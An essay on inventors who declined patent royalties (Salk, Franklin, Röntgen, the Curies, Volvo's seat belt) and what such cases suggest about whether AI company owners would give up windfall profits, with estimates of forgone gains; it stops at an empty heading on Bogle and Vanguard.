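# When inventors renounced enormous private gains, and what that predicts for AGI windfalls

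## Exclusive rights, private gain and the AI windfall

Most inventors try to earn money from their inventions, and patent law exists partly to help them. A few have instead let the public use a valuable technology for free, or taken much less than the market would have paid. Jonas Salk, who led the development of the first successful polio vaccine, is the usual example. Companies that build artificial intelligence may one day earn more than any business in history, and these cases bear on whether to expect their owners to give up those fortunes too.

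An inventor who declines to patent something gives up a fortune only if the fortune would have come through a patent. Most of the fortune that AI companies might make would not come through patents.

### How an invention becomes private wealth

To get rich from an invention, an inventor needs a way to keep copiers out or make them pay. If anyone may copy a new device, several firms will, and competition between them pushes the price down towards the cost of making it. Buyers then gain a great deal, while the inventor gains little.

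A patent does this by law. It gives its owner an exclusive right, which is the power to stop others from using an invention or to charge them for it. A government grants a patent to an applicant who shows that the invention is new, useful and not obvious to a specialist. In return, the applicant must publish a description that would let a specialist reproduce the invention. The right generally lasts twenty years from the date of application, though for most of the twentieth century the United States counted seventeen years from the grant. It applies only in the territory of the office that granted it. The inventor's employer, such as a company or university, often owns the patent because employment contracts commonly transfer inventions to the employer.

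A patent owner can make the product and sell it without competition, or let others make it. Permission to use someone else's exclusive right is called a licence, and the usual fee is a royalty, either a percentage of sales or a fixed sum per unit. To use made-up figures, if manufacturers sell $200 million of a device each year and pay a 3% royalty, the patent owner receives $6 million a year, or $90 million over the fifteen years left on the patent. The device may be worth billions to its users, and stories about noble inventors tend to quote that figure, but an owner who gave the patent away would lose the $90 million.

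Inventors can also keep copiers out by telling nobody how their invention works. Information counts as a trade secret if it has commercial value because others do not know it, and if its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it hidden. The holder does not have to apply for protection, which lasts as long as the secret does. This protection is weaker than a patent. The law punishes theft, but a rival who works out the same thing independently, or who learns it by buying the product and taking it apart, may use it. A patent would stop that rival, but it requires publication and eventually expires, so inventors have to choose early on between patenting an invention and keeping it secret.

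The very largest fortunes usually come from owning shares in a company. A share is a claim on part of whatever the company pays out and part of the price if somebody buys the company, and it normally carries a vote. Its value depends on what investors expect the company to earn, so a founder can become a billionaire while the company has made little profit. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), which proposes that AI firms promise in advance to donate part of any extreme profits, gives an example that involves no patents or royalties. In 2005, when Facebook was valued at $100 million, it gave Mark Zuckerberg options to buy its shares at six cents each. He used them in 2012 and again in 2013, each time paying $3.6 million for 60 million shares. The first block was worth $2.04 billion and the second $3.31 billion.

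### What release into the public domain does

An invention is in the public domain when nobody holds an exclusive right over it. Most inventions enter it when their patents expire. An inventor can also put one there deliberately, by publishing the details without applying for a patent or by formally surrendering a patent.

Once an inventor publishes an invention without patenting it, anyone may make, sell or alter it without asking. This is nearly irreversible, because patent offices must refuse later applications for an invention that is no longer new. In most countries this applies to the inventor too from the day of publication, though the United States gives inventors a year to apply.

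Renouncing a patent is a more limited gift than it sounds, though. Manufacturers still charge for what they make, so a product in the public domain can be expensive. Another firm can patent an improvement or a better manufacturing process and collect royalties on that. The inventor can still earn money by selling the product, advising the companies that make it, or taking a salaried post that fame brings. The inventor also loses any say in how others use the invention. Someone who cares mainly about low prices or safe manufacture may do better to take out the patent and license it cheaply, on conditions.

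### Where the money in AI sits

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their revenue by selling access to models that run on computers they own or rent. Customers send in tasks and get back results, but they do not get the weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so the companies guard the weights of their best models as trade secrets, along with much of what they know about training.

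Patents matter much less in AI. Google holds a US patent on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, but its rivals built their businesses on the published design. A company applying for a patent would have to describe what it most wants to hide, and it might wait two or three years for approval, by which time the model would be out of date.

A competitor who learned every secret of a leading laboratory would still need the chips to train and run a model of that size, and few organisations can afford them. NVIDIA, which designs most of those chips, took in $115.8 billion of revenue in the three months to October 25, 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres.

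*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a longer report with the same title as the 2019 paper, explains why the gains might collect in a few places. AI research was already concentrated in a handful of firms with unusual access to talent, data and computing power. Serving one more customer costs little compared with building the system, which favours the largest firms. A model that can apply what it learns in one field to another also favours firms that work in many fields. And if machines replace workers, a smaller share of a company's income goes to wages and a larger share to its owners, who are already a fairly small and rich group. O'Keefe and colleagues treat none of this as settled. If skills transferred badly between fields, each industry might have its own monopoly, and methods that need less data would weaken the advantage of holding a lot of it. But the argument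 about owners holds in either case, because profits belong to shareholders however many firms win.

Wealth held as shares can also grow or shrink very quickly. Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns stakes in companies including Anthropic and the rocket company SpaceX. It gained $99.03 billion on such holdings in the second quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's results. In the next quarter it lost $8.66 billion on them. Net income fell to $26.47 billion that quarter, even though operating income had risen by 30% over the year. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) attributes most of the fall to the swing from investment gains to losses.

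An AI company would lose very little by promising never to file another patent. It would still have its secret weights and its computers, so its shares would be worth about the same as before. To make a sacrifice comparable to an inventor's refusal of royalties, the owners would have to give away shares or accept a limit on the profit they can receive from them. The company could also publish the weights, as some developers do, but users would still need computers to run them, and a company with plenty of computers could keep charging for that.

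A person who owns an invention can decide alone not to patent it, but a company's profits belong to all its shareholders, who in an AI company usually include outside investors and employees as well as founders. A founder can give away only a personal stake. Shares also carry votes, so a founder can give up the money and keep the power to direct the company, while someone who puts an invention into the public domain gives up control of it as well.

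### AGI and the size of a windfall

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions vary. O'Keefe and colleagues' 2019 paper cites a survey that asked researchers about machines that can do "every task better and more cheaply than humans", which includes physical work and adds a condition about cost. That condition matters for profits. A system that matched a good lawyer would be a major scientific achievement, but it would be a poor business if it cost more to run than the lawyer's salary.

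A windfall is annual profit from AI on an unprecedented scale. The 2019 paper defines it as profit that a firm could not earn without economically transformative breakthroughs in AI. In the 2020 report, O'Keefe and colleagues define it by size and suggest an indicative threshold for profit before income tax of 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year.

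A company could build AGI without earning a windfall. If several companies reached AGI at about the same time and undercut one another's prices, users would get most of the benefit and perhaps no company would come near the windfall threshold. A firm might also cross that threshold without building AGI, for instance by selling chips to everyone trying to build it.

The threshold is somewhat over $1 trillion in current dollars. Gross world product was $118.35 trillion in 2025, the latest complete year, according to World Bank figures in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED series *Gross Domestic Product for World*, and 1% of that is $1.18 trillion. For 2026, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) forecast $126.3 trillion in April. By October the IMF's forecast had passed $128 trillion, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which makes the threshold about $1.28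 trillion. These figures all use market exchange rates. Adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries would raise the April figure to $222.8 trillion and the threshold to $2.2 trillion, but market rates give the more natural comparison because companies report profits in ordinary dollars.

No company has come close. Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company, holds the record for a completed year, having reported net income of $161.1 billion for 2022, when oil prices were very high (Aramco, 2023). The South China Morning Post's *Oil giant Saudi Aramco makes record US$161 billion profit* called it the highest profit by any publicly listed firm. Alphabet was the most profitable company of 2025, as 陆如翊 (2026) reported in *能源企业500强排名全面下滑*, an article on that year's Fortune Global 500 list, but its profit was well below Aramco's 2022 figure.

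| | Annual profit | Share of gross world product | Source of profit figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Windfall threshold, 2026 | about $1,280 billion | 1% | |
| Aramco, 2022 | $161.1 billion | 0.16% | Aramco |
| Alphabet, 2025 | $132.2 billion | 0.11% | 陆如翊 |
| NVIDIA, late April to late October 2026, doubled to give a yearly rate | $250 billion | 0.20% | NVIDIA |

The company figures are profits after tax, so they understate how close each firm came to a threshold based on profit before tax. The difference is large for Aramco because Saudi Arabia takes roughly half of the company's profit in tax. Aramco's 2022 profit before tax was around $300 billion, or 0.3% of that year's gross world product.

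NVIDIA, in the last row of the table, earned $125 billion in six months and will almost certainly pass Aramco's record when its financial year closes in January 2027. Its quarterly net income, $65.3 billion, was about double that of a year earlier. A little over two more doublings would bring it to the windfall threshold. They may not happen, since each would require customers to spend hundreds of billions of dollars more every year. Still, in 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues described a windfall as unlikely but not implausible, and the gap has since narrowed.

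Alphabet's results show a weakness in using annual profit as the measure. Its $99 billion gain in one quarter came from a rise in the value of shares it owned, which accounting rules count as income. A company could in principle approach the threshold in a good year for the stock market and fall far below it the next. Meanwhile, an AI developer's shareholders can become enormously rich on the expectation of profits it has not yet made.

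### Four conditions

Four features of the historical cases probably determine how relevant they are to AI companies. The first is scale, meaning how much money the creator would have made by keeping the right and how that compares with a trillion dollars a year. The second is the type of institution, because a salaried scientist, a university and a company with investors face different duties and pressures when deciding what to do with an invention. The third is competition, which can encourage or discourage generosity. A firm may give a technology away to win users, or may find that it cannot afford to be generous when its rivals promise nothing. The fourth is timing, because promising to share money that may never come costs much less at the time than handing over money already in the bank.

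## What counts as renouncing a gain: Salk and the polio vaccine

Scale, institution, competition and timing can help explain an inventor's sacrifice only if the inventor made one. Many stories about generous inventors show only that the inventor held no patent, which can happen for several reasons, most of them unrelated to generosity.

Someone renounces a private gain if they knowingly give it up, it was available, they had a right to take it, and they get nothing worth as much in return. Jonas Salk's polio vaccine is the best-known case, but it does badly on most of these four tests.

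### The four tests

Availability means that the inventor could have had the gain. This usually requires a patentable invention and people who would have paid to use it. Ownership means that the gain was the renouncer's to give up. If a university owns the patent, the employee who made the invention cannot renounce the royalties, though the university can.

Knowledge means that the renouncer had a fair idea of how large the gain would be. Someone who gives away a painting without realising it is a Rembrandt has not renounced a fortune. Net cost means that the renouncer got nothing of equal worth in return, whether money or another benefit such as market share or the end of a lawsuit.

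Each test can be partly met. An inventor who charges a 1% royalty when manufacturers would have paid 5% has renounced most of the gain. The tests also leave out motive. Someone who gives up a fortune in order to be admired can meet them, and a very unselfish person may never have a fortune to give up. Motive helps predict what the same person would do with more at stake, but it is much harder to establish than whether a patent was available.

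### What the tests rule out

Some inventors simply fail to patent their work. In 1975 Georges Köhler and César Milstein, in Cambridge, published a method for making large amounts of a single antibody. Many of today's best-selling drugs depend on this method. The public body that handled patents for British research saw no immediate practical use for it and did not apply. That was a very expensive mistake, but nobody involved had knowingly turned down a fortune.

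Governments sometimes compel a company to license its patents. In 1949 the US Justice Department sued AT&T, the national telephone monopoly, to separate it from Western Electric, the subsidiary that made its equipment. They settled in January 1956 with a consent decree, a court order whose terms both parties accept. AT&T had to license its nearly 8,000 existing patents to almost any American applicant for free, and its future patents for a reasonable fee. The patents included some on the transistor, so other firms gained an enormous amount. But AT&T kept Western Electric and its telephone business, which were worth more to it than the royalties. AT&T therefore fails the test of net cost, and it would not have offered those terms without the lawsuit.

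Strategic openness, which means giving a technology away because wide adoption benefits the giver more than licence fees would, fails the same test. For example, Google lets phone makers use the core of its Android operating system for free, and the phones bring people to Google's search engine and app store. Motives are often mixed, as they were in the release of the World Wide Web, and the test is whether the giver expected to end up worse off.

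Philanthropy after getting rich is harder to classify, because the donor may give up a very large sum. Bill Gates has given away tens of billions of dollars from a fortune he made by charging for Microsoft's software. But his customers had already paid, and he knew exactly how much he had before deciding how much to give and where. An inventor who forgoes a patent leaves the money with the invention's users and has no say in how they spend it. Both are generous, but doing one is weak evidence that someone would do the other.

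An inventor may also have nothing to patent, in which case declining to patent costs nothing.

### Salk's answer and the lawyers' answer

On April 12, 1955, the epidemiologist Thomas Francis announced that a trial involving nearly two million children had shown Salk's vaccine to be safe and effective. Later that day, Edward R. Murrow asked Salk on CBS television who owned the patent. "Well, the people, I would say," Salk replied. "There is no patent." According to Retro Report's *Could You Patent the Sun?*, he paused, then added with a laugh, "Could you patent the sun?"

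Before Murrow asked his question, two institutions had already explored a patent: the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis (now the March of Dimes), which had funded Salk's work, and the University of Pittsburgh, which employed him. The Los Angeles Times' *On Jonas Salk's 100th birthday, a celebration of his polio vaccine* reports this, drawing on David Oshinsky's 2005 history of the disease. Salk talked them out of it, saying that his techniques were not novel and that he had built on years of other people's work. Their patent attorney reported that any patentable novelty "would lie within an extremely narrow scope and would be of doubtful value."

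The journalist Brian Palmer puts the legal advice more strongly in SBS's *Jonas Salk*, using documents that the historian Jane Smith found in the Foundation's archives. He says the lawyers concluded that the vaccine was not novel enough and that a patent application would fail. The other version differs slightly because it allows for a narrow patent of doubtful value. In both versions, no one could have obtained a broad patent and used it to charge everyone who made a polio vaccine.

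The science supports the lawyers, because patent examiners compare an invention with the prior art, meaning everything already public, and that included most of what went into the vaccine. Salk's laboratory grew poliovirus in monkey kidney cells, killed it with formaldehyde, and injected it to provoke an immune response. AAI's *Polio Vaccine* (2026), a history from the American Association of Immunologists, explains that John Enders, Thomas Weller and Frederick Robbins had worked out how to grow the virus outside nerve tissue in 1949, which won them the 1954 Nobel Prize. Salk and Francis had made a killed-virus vaccine against influenza in the 1940s, which the US Army gave to eight million soldiers. The virologist Isabel Morgan had published evidence that killed poliovirus could protect against polio, though she did not test it on people.

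Salk's contribution was to make the combination work in humans and to prove that it did, which was difficult and extremely valuable. But patents protect this kind of contribution badly. Salk might have been able to patent the exact conditions for killing the virus, but a competitor could probably have avoided the patent by using slightly different ones.

Publication had further narrowed the options for a patent. Salk described his first human experiments in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in March 1953. American law allowed one year after publication to apply for a patent, so by the time of the Murrow interview it was too late to patent anything described in that article. Most other countries allowed no such delay.

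### Whose vaccine was it?

Salk probably would not have owned even a valid patent on the vaccine. KQED's *Jonas Salk*, a report on an interview with the biographer Charlotte Jacobs, states that his agreement with the Foundation did not allow him to patent it. This made sense because the polio work had begun as a job for the Foundation. *The Jonas Salk Papers*, Ludgate and Rampelt's guide to the university's archive, recounts that the Foundation's research director, Harry Weaver, recruited Salk to help identify the types of poliovirus soon after Salk came to Pittsburgh in 1947.

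In Salk's laboratory, Elsie Ward, a senior technician, was mainly responsible for growing the virus, and Julius Youngner worked on the cultures that made production possible. A patent application must name everyone who contributed to the inventive idea, so a successful one might have listed several inventors.

Almost everyone inside the Foundation believed that the public had already bought the vaccine through donations and that charging a royalty would make people pay twice. The Foundation's fundraising began in 1938 with a radio address by President Roosevelt, and the public mailed millions of dimes to the White House, according to Invention & Technology's *The Making Of The Polio Vaccine*. Palmer reports that the Foundation's budget grew from $3 million to $50 million in the thirteen years before the vaccine's release, and that 80 million people gave money in the release year alone. The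 national trial cost over $17 million, or more than $211 million in 2026 dollars.

Salk's first sentence to Murrow was therefore close to literally true, since "the people" had financed the vaccine and had a better claim to it than he did. His comparison to the sun was much weaker because, unlike the sun, a vaccine takes years of laboratory work.

### Did Salk give up very little, or would he have refused anyway?

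Salk arguably turned down nothing. The attorney's report, the agreement with the Foundation, and Salk's own statement that the methods were not new all support this view. Robert Cook-Deegan, who studied intellectual property at Duke University, roughly agrees in a passage quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *Jonas Salk's 100th birthday and the conquest of polio* (2014). He writes that the decision not to apply for a patent came mainly from the expectation that an application would fail, and calls the usual moral interpretation "simply wrong."

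A defender can reply that Salk and the Foundation would have refused the money even if a patent had been easy to get. The best evidence is Palmer's report that the Foundation had already promised to give the formula and production process to several drug companies for free before it decided against applying for a patent. An organisation planning to live on royalties would not have done that. Palmer thinks the most likely purpose of a patent was to stop companies from selling poor copies, and finds no sign that the Foundation meant to profit.

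That worry about quality was reasonable. Within weeks of the launch, doctors reported polio in newly vaccinated children, and investigators found that Cutter Laboratories had released 120,000 doses containing live virus. The vaccine paralysed 56 children, five of whom died, and the infection spread to other people, paralysing 113 and killing five more. Cutter was an approved manufacturer, so it is hard to know whether a patent licence with strict conditions would have prevented this.

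Salk's personal attitude is fairly well documented too. The New York Times reported in July 1955 that he had little interest in making money and grouped it with mink coats and Cadillacs. He also told the owners' lawyers that there was nothing new to protect, which someone hoping to get rich from a patent would be unlikely to do. The Tyee's *Jonas Salk* (2013), an opinion article, adds that Salk's son Peter found a 1955 patent application among his father's papers, with handwritten margin notes questioning both the value and the ethics of profiting from the vaccine. If so, Salk had both objections. The claim rests on this one article, though, which also credits the government with most of the funding, while other accounts credit the Foundation.

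Many of Salk's colleagues disapproved of medical patents, so a researcher who expected their criticism had a selfish reason to refuse a patent as well as an unselfish one. Albert Sabin, whose oral vaccine later replaced Salk's, said that people urged him to patent it and that he declined, calling it "my gift to all the world's children," according to *Albert Bruce Sabin*, a biographical article. Medical patents had drawn criticism long before then. In 1898, after five refusals, the United States granted Emil von Behring a patent on the process for making diphtheria antitoxin. The medical editorial *A U. S. Patent on Antitoxin* (1898) called the patent an outrage that would lead to the deaths of thousands of children. An inventor could therefore patent a way of making a life-saving biological medicine if the patent office accepted it as new, but risked similar condemnation from colleagues.

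Retro Report gives the physicist Enrico Fermi as another example, quoting his view that scientists had "no proprietary rights" in their creations. Fermi is an awkward choice because he and his Italian colleagues had patented their work on slow neutrons in the 1930s and later obtained compensation from the US government for using it. Scientists' statements about patents in this period are not a reliable guide to their conduct.

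Salk's later career raises a similar doubt. In the 1980s he helped found a company to develop an HIV treatment, and the company sought patents. The Tyee reports that Kevin Kimberlin, the venture capitalist who backed the project, insisted on a patent, and that Salk came to accept it as the only way to get the work done. Palmer describes it less sadly, saying that Salk recognised the use of financial incentives. In both accounts, Salk sought exclusive rights once investors were paying, although he had given a vaccine away while working for a charity. The change of funder seems to explain this better than a change of character, because a charity can pay for research out of donations while investors need some prospect of a return.

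The two readings are compatible. Little gain was available, and Salk and the Foundation probably did not want it anyway. But only the first reading is well established. The second concerns a choice they never faced, and Cook-Deegan is right that nobody will ever know whether the Foundation or the university would have taken a valuable patent if their lawyers had said they could get one. The free transfer of the process makes profiteering unlikely, but a modest royalty to fund more research would have been easy to defend, and many charities and universities now collect one.

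### What Salk got instead

Salk became one of the most famous people in the world. Jacobs (2015), in *5 Things You May Not Know About Jonas Salk*, writes that Salk could not enter a restaurant without causing a stir, and that for years he appeared beside Churchill and Gandhi on lists of the most revered people. With the Foundation's money he built the Salk Institute, designed by Louis Kahn, in La Jolla, California. Basil O'Connor, who ran the Foundation, insisted on using Salk's name because he could not raise the money without it.

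Fame also hurt him. Con artists and stalkers pursued him, and many scientists thought he had sought publicity and failed to credit others. Salk told his secretary he wished it had never happened. Most of this, good and bad, came from defeating polio and would have followed whether or not he held a patent. The most likely exception is the Institute, which depended on a charity whose donors saw Salk as a public servant. They might have been less willing to pay for it if he had collected a royalty on every injection.

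So Salk had little to lose by going without a patent and may have gained from it. That makes his behaviour in 1955 poor evidence of what people do when they could take billions, even though he was evidently uninterested in money.

### Where the $7 billion comes from

Many articles put Salk's sacrifice at $7 billion. San Diego Free Press' *Dr. Billionaire, Meet Dr. Salk* (2016) quotes a 2012 Forbes analysis as concluding that Salk "would have been richer by $7 billion" with a patent. Mental Floss' *12 Innocuous Facts About Jonas Salk* repeats the number as a Forbes estimate just after explaining that the vaccine was not novel enough to patent.

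The estimate came from Amar Prabhu, a contributor to the Forbes website, but earlier accounts of it gave a much smaller sum. Ethics Alarms' blog post *Exemplary Ethical Conduct I'm Embarrassed I Didn't Know About Dept* (2013) gives $2.5 billion for Salk and $5 billion to $6 billion for Sabin. A year later, MedCity News' *Would Salk patent an Ebola vaccine?* (2014) put Salk's figure at about $2 billion, and Why Evolution Is True put it at over $2 billion. The number in circulation roughly tripled within four years. Somebody may have credited Salk with Sabin's share as well, since the two vaccines together come to $7.5 billion or more, or Forbes may have changed the article.

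Any estimate of the money Salk gave up assumes that he could have obtained a broad patent, although the attorney expected a narrow one at best. It also assumes that the money would have gone to Salk personally rather than to the Foundation or the university. If it counts sales outside the United States, it assumes valid patents there too, despite the 1953 publication.

The $7 billion estimate looks too high even if all of that is granted. Manufacturers produced about 400 million doses of the Salk vaccine between 1955 and 1962, according to AAI. Spread over those doses, $7 billion is a royalty of $17.50 per dose, or about $2 in 1955 money if the estimate is in 2012 dollars. At a royalty rate of 3%, a dose would have had to cost about $68 to yield that much, when the median American family had an income of about $85 a week and each child needed three doses. Ethics Alarms suggests that patents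 would have made the vaccines about 25% more expensive. Even at that much higher rate, a dose would have had to cost $8 before the royalty.

Later sales would not have closed the gap. Sabin's vaccine won American approval in 1961 and soon displaced Salk's because it was easier to give and protected people for longer. Some countries kept using Salk's, so the total was somewhat higher than 400 million doses. But an American patent granted in 1955 would have expired in 1972, and the United States returned to a version of Salk's vaccine only in 1999, so Salk would have earned nothing from the version that American children receive today.

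The smaller estimate, $2.5 billion, equals about 73 cents a dose in 1955 dollars. That is less absurd, but it assumes the same patent that never existed. Salk himself probably gave up almost nothing.

### Franklin, Röntgen and the Curies

Three older cases often appear beside Salk's, and each of them does better on the tests.

Benjamin Franklin designed an improved fireplace, now known as the Franklin stove, in the early 1740s. He writes in his *Autobiography* that the governor of Pennsylvania offered him a patent giving him the sole right to sell it for a term of years. He declined, on the principle that people who benefit from others' inventions should be glad to share their own. Nobody has shown that Salk received such an offer. Franklin also had some idea of the patent's value, because a friend who owned an iron furnace was making money by casting the plates. The main doubt is whether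 the gain was enormous, since Pennsylvania was a small market and Franklin already had a successful printing business. He also wrote this account more than forty years later, and it reflects well on him. He adds that a London ironmonger patented an altered version and was said to have made "a little fortune by it," so declining the patent in Pennsylvania did not keep the design free elsewhere.

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in Germany in 1895. Nobody could patent the rays themselves, and the glass tubes that produced them were already common in physics laboratories. But Röntgen might have patented improved tubes or particular uses, and companies wanted to deal with him. In Otto Glasser's 1931 biography, Max Levy, an engineer at the electrical firm AEG, recalls approaching Röntgen about an agreement on future discoveries. According to Levy, Röntgen answered that discoveries belonged to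 humanity and that patents and contracts should not restrict them. He probably gave up a good income, though any figure would be a guess. He won the first Nobel Prize in Physics in 1901 and left the prize money to his university.

Marie and Pierre Curie have the strongest claim to having renounced a gain. They discovered radium in 1898 and spent years working out how to extract it from tonnes of ore. In her 1923 biography of her husband, Marie Curie writes that they took out no patent and published everything, including the method of preparation. She says friends told her the rights would have paid for a proper laboratory, but that she still thinks the decision was right. Eve Curie's 1937 biography of her mother describes the couple discussing the money before they turned it down. They could not have patented the element, and they had published some of the chemistry early, so a patent on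 the process might have been open to challenge. But giving up the rights had a clear cost. In 1921 Marie Curie could not afford a gram of radium for her own research, and American women raised about $100,000 to buy her one.

| | Availability | Ownership | Knowledge | Net cost | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salk, polio vaccine | Narrow patent at best | No, by agreement with the Foundation | Knew demand would be huge, thought a patent worth little | Close to zero | Not a renunciation of a fortune |
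| Franklin, stove | Yes, by his own account | Yes | Roughly | Probably modest | Real but small |
| Röntgen, X-rays | Tubes and uses, not the rays | Probably | Roughly, since firms approached him | Uncertain, perhaps large | Probably real |
| The Curies, radium | Process, not the element | Probably | Yes, by their daughter's account | Large for people of their means | Real, though the patent might not have held |

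## How large the forgone gains were

Franklin, Röntgen and the Curies probably gave something up, but none of them left a reliable figure for how much. An invention's value to the world is a poor estimate of the inventor's loss, because even an inventor who keeps every right collects only a small part of that value.

Economists use "appropriability" to mean the share of an invention's social value that its creator can capture as profit. The owner of a drug that most patients would value at $50,000 cannot charge that much if a rival drug works almost as well for $2,000, or if few patients have $50,000. Families and employers also benefit when patients recover, and pay nothing. Once the patent expires, later patients get nearly the whole benefit.

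### The 2.2% estimate

Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators across the US economy captured about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to consumers, mainly through lower prices.

He was measuring Schumpeterian profit, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, which is the profit from innovation above a normal return for the money invested and the risk taken. A company that spends $100 million on research and earns back just enough to satisfy its investors has made no Schumpeterian profit, however useful the research was.

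His model begins with an industry in which competition keeps the price equal to the cost of production. Suppose a part costs $10 to make and sells for $10, and then someone finds a way to make it for $6. If the innovator can keep a fraction α of the saving, the new price is:

new price = new cost + α × (old cost − new cost)

If α, the innovator's share of the gain, is 25%, the part sells for $7, and the innovator makes $1 on each one while the buyer saves $3. If α is 7%, Nordhaus's central estimate for the first year of an innovation, the price falls to $6.28 and the buyer saves $3.72 of the $4 gain.

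He could not observe α, so he inferred it from official data on businesses outside farming. Economists often measure innovation by the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain. If innovators had kept most of the gains, profit margins should have been much wider when this measure grew quickly, but they were only slightly wider. Eight versions of the calculation put α between 5.9% and 10.4%.

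Even this small share shrinks as patents expire, competitors find ways around them and better products appear. Nordhaus assumed that it falls by about 20% a year. If an innovation saves the public $100 million every year, the innovator makes $7 million in the first year, but only $2.6 million a year after five years and less than $1 million after ten.

Nordhaus calculated all future profits as a share of all future benefits, discounting both at 10% a year and assuming the economy grows by 3% a year. The simplest version of this calculation, with the rounded inputs of 7% and 20%, gives 1.8%. His own result is 2.2%, and his different estimates range from 1.3% to 3.3%.

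The 20% annual erosion rate is the weakest part of the estimate. Nordhaus took it from research on how often owners renew their patents, because his own data gave impossible answers, with profits growing as innovations aged. α is between 1.5% and 5.2% if profits erode by 10% a year, and between 14% and 21% if they erode by 40%. But Schumpeterian profits average a little over half a per cent of output in either case, so the finding that innovators keep very little is more reliable than the 7% estimate of α.

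The average also covers very different industries. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of the research, points out that drug companies with strong patents can keep a large part of the value they create, while nobody can own the knowledge behind a better weather forecast. The data cover only US profits and productivity, although inventions cross borders in both directions. Schumpeterian profit also excludes the normal return on research, which an inventor who waives all royalties loses too. The 2.2% is good evidence that social value is the wrong measure of a sacrifice, but it doesn't show how much a particular inventor gave up.

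### Volvo's seat belt

For a patented product, a better estimate starts from the sales on which the owner could have charged:

forgone gain = royalty per unit × units sold per year × years of protection × chance that the patent holds

The last term accounts for the possibility that a patent office or court would reject the patent. That term was close to zero for Salk's vaccine, and the $7 billion polio figure leaves it out.

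Volvo's three-point seat belt is a useful test case because it sold in enormous numbers and Volvo did hold a patent on it. Nils Bohlin, an engineer Volvo had hired from the aircraft maker Saab, designed a belt that held both the chest and the hips and that a driver could fasten with one hand. Volvo filed for a Swedish patent on August 29, 1958, according to *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, a history from the German patent office (DPMA). The American patent followed in July 1962. In the popular story, Volvo then gave the patent away to save lives.

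Other carmakers almost certainly used Volvo's three-point belt design for free. Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* says the industry used it "without payment or claims". It is less clear when Volvo opened the patent. Volvo Cars' *3-point safety belt from Volvo* says the company did so "immediately", while Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* puts the decision around 1963, by which time all Volvos had front belts.

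Evidence from the time is harder to find. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction accepted the story as well documented, but the oldest source it cites for the free release is a 2009 Volvo press release. It also traced a popular quotation, in which Volvo supposedly said the belt "had more value as a free life-saving tool", to a 2013 article on a British car site. Neither of Volvo's own accounts quotes a licence or an announcement from the period. Volvo evidently collected no royalties, but it is much less clear that its managers deliberately gave up a large sum.

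Volvo might have had trouble collecting royalties on Nils Bohlin's three-point seat belt, because a carmaker that did not want to pay would have pointed to earlier designs in court. Two Americans, Roger Griswold and Hugh DeHaven, had patented a three-point belt in 1955. Its straps formed a Y, while Bohlin's formed a V, which stayed in place better. Volvo Cars describes his design as "geometrical perfection rather than a cutting-edge innovation". Bengt Odelgard and Per-Olof Weman, two engineers at the Swedish electricity company Vattenfall, had also developed a diagonal belt by crashing cars and dropping them from a crane. Vattenfall says that Volvo based its 1959 belt on their work.

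The royalty on Bohlin's seat belt can only be guessed at, but another small car part offers some guidance. Robert Kearns held patents on the intermittent windscreen wiper and sued the carmakers that used it. A jury awarded him 90 cents for each of 12,564,107 Chrysler vehicles, and an appeal court upheld the verdict in *Kearns v. Chrysler Corp* (Lourie, 1994). Deseret News' *Inventor of intermittent wipers wins again* reports that Chrysler had proposed 5 cents and Kearns $29.19, and that Ford paid slightly more than 50 cents a car. A seat belt matters more than a wiper, but carmakers had alternatives to Bohlin's. When the United States required shoulder belts in new cars from 1968, American manufacturers mostly fitted separate lap and shoulder belts, and switched to a combined belt only in the mid-1970s.

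That delay also reduces the number of cars to count. The American patent lasted seventeen years, until July 1979, but the domestic industry used three-point belts widely for only the last five or six of them. At about 10 million cars a year, that is some 55 million cars. Europeans adopted the belt earlier, but Germany did not require belts in new cars until 1974, and the European patents expired sooner. Another 45 million cars there and elsewhere seems a fair guess. The total of about 100 million averages about 6 million a year over seventeen years.

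| | Royalty per car | Cars per year | Years | Chance patent holds | Forgone gain | In 2026 dollars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | $0.05 | 3 million | 17 | 25% | $0.6 million | $4 million |
| Middle | $0.90 | 6 million | 17 | 50% | $46 million | $280 million |
| High | $5.00 | 10 million | 17 | 80% | $680 million | $4 billion |

The middle row uses the Chrysler jury's royalty and assumes the patent had a 50% chance of being upheld. The high row assumes a royalty more than five times the jury's and a patent that would probably have survived every challenge. Both ignore legal costs, and the conversion to 2026 dollars assumes all the money arrived in 1975.

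All three rows also rely on hindsight. Around 1960 many drivers disliked seat belts, and Volvo could not have known that governments would one day require them. John Hetrick, who patented an airbag in 1953, earned little from it because carmakers did not offer airbags widely until after his patent had expired. Volvo's managers might reasonably have expected the seat belt patent to earn little too. Volvo also gained something by sharing the belt. Priceonomics notes that doing so suited a company that was selling itself on safety, so its openness was partly strategic.

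Volvo Group cites an estimate that the belt has saved at least a million lives. The US Department of Transportation values a life at roughly $13 million when it weighs the costs and benefits of safety rules, so the belt's social value would be $13 trillion. That is more than 40,000 times the middle estimate of what Volvo gave up. Applying Nordhaus's 2.2% to the $13 trillion would suggest that Volvo renounced $286 billion, which is absurd for a part that cost a few dollars.

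### Bogle and Vanguard

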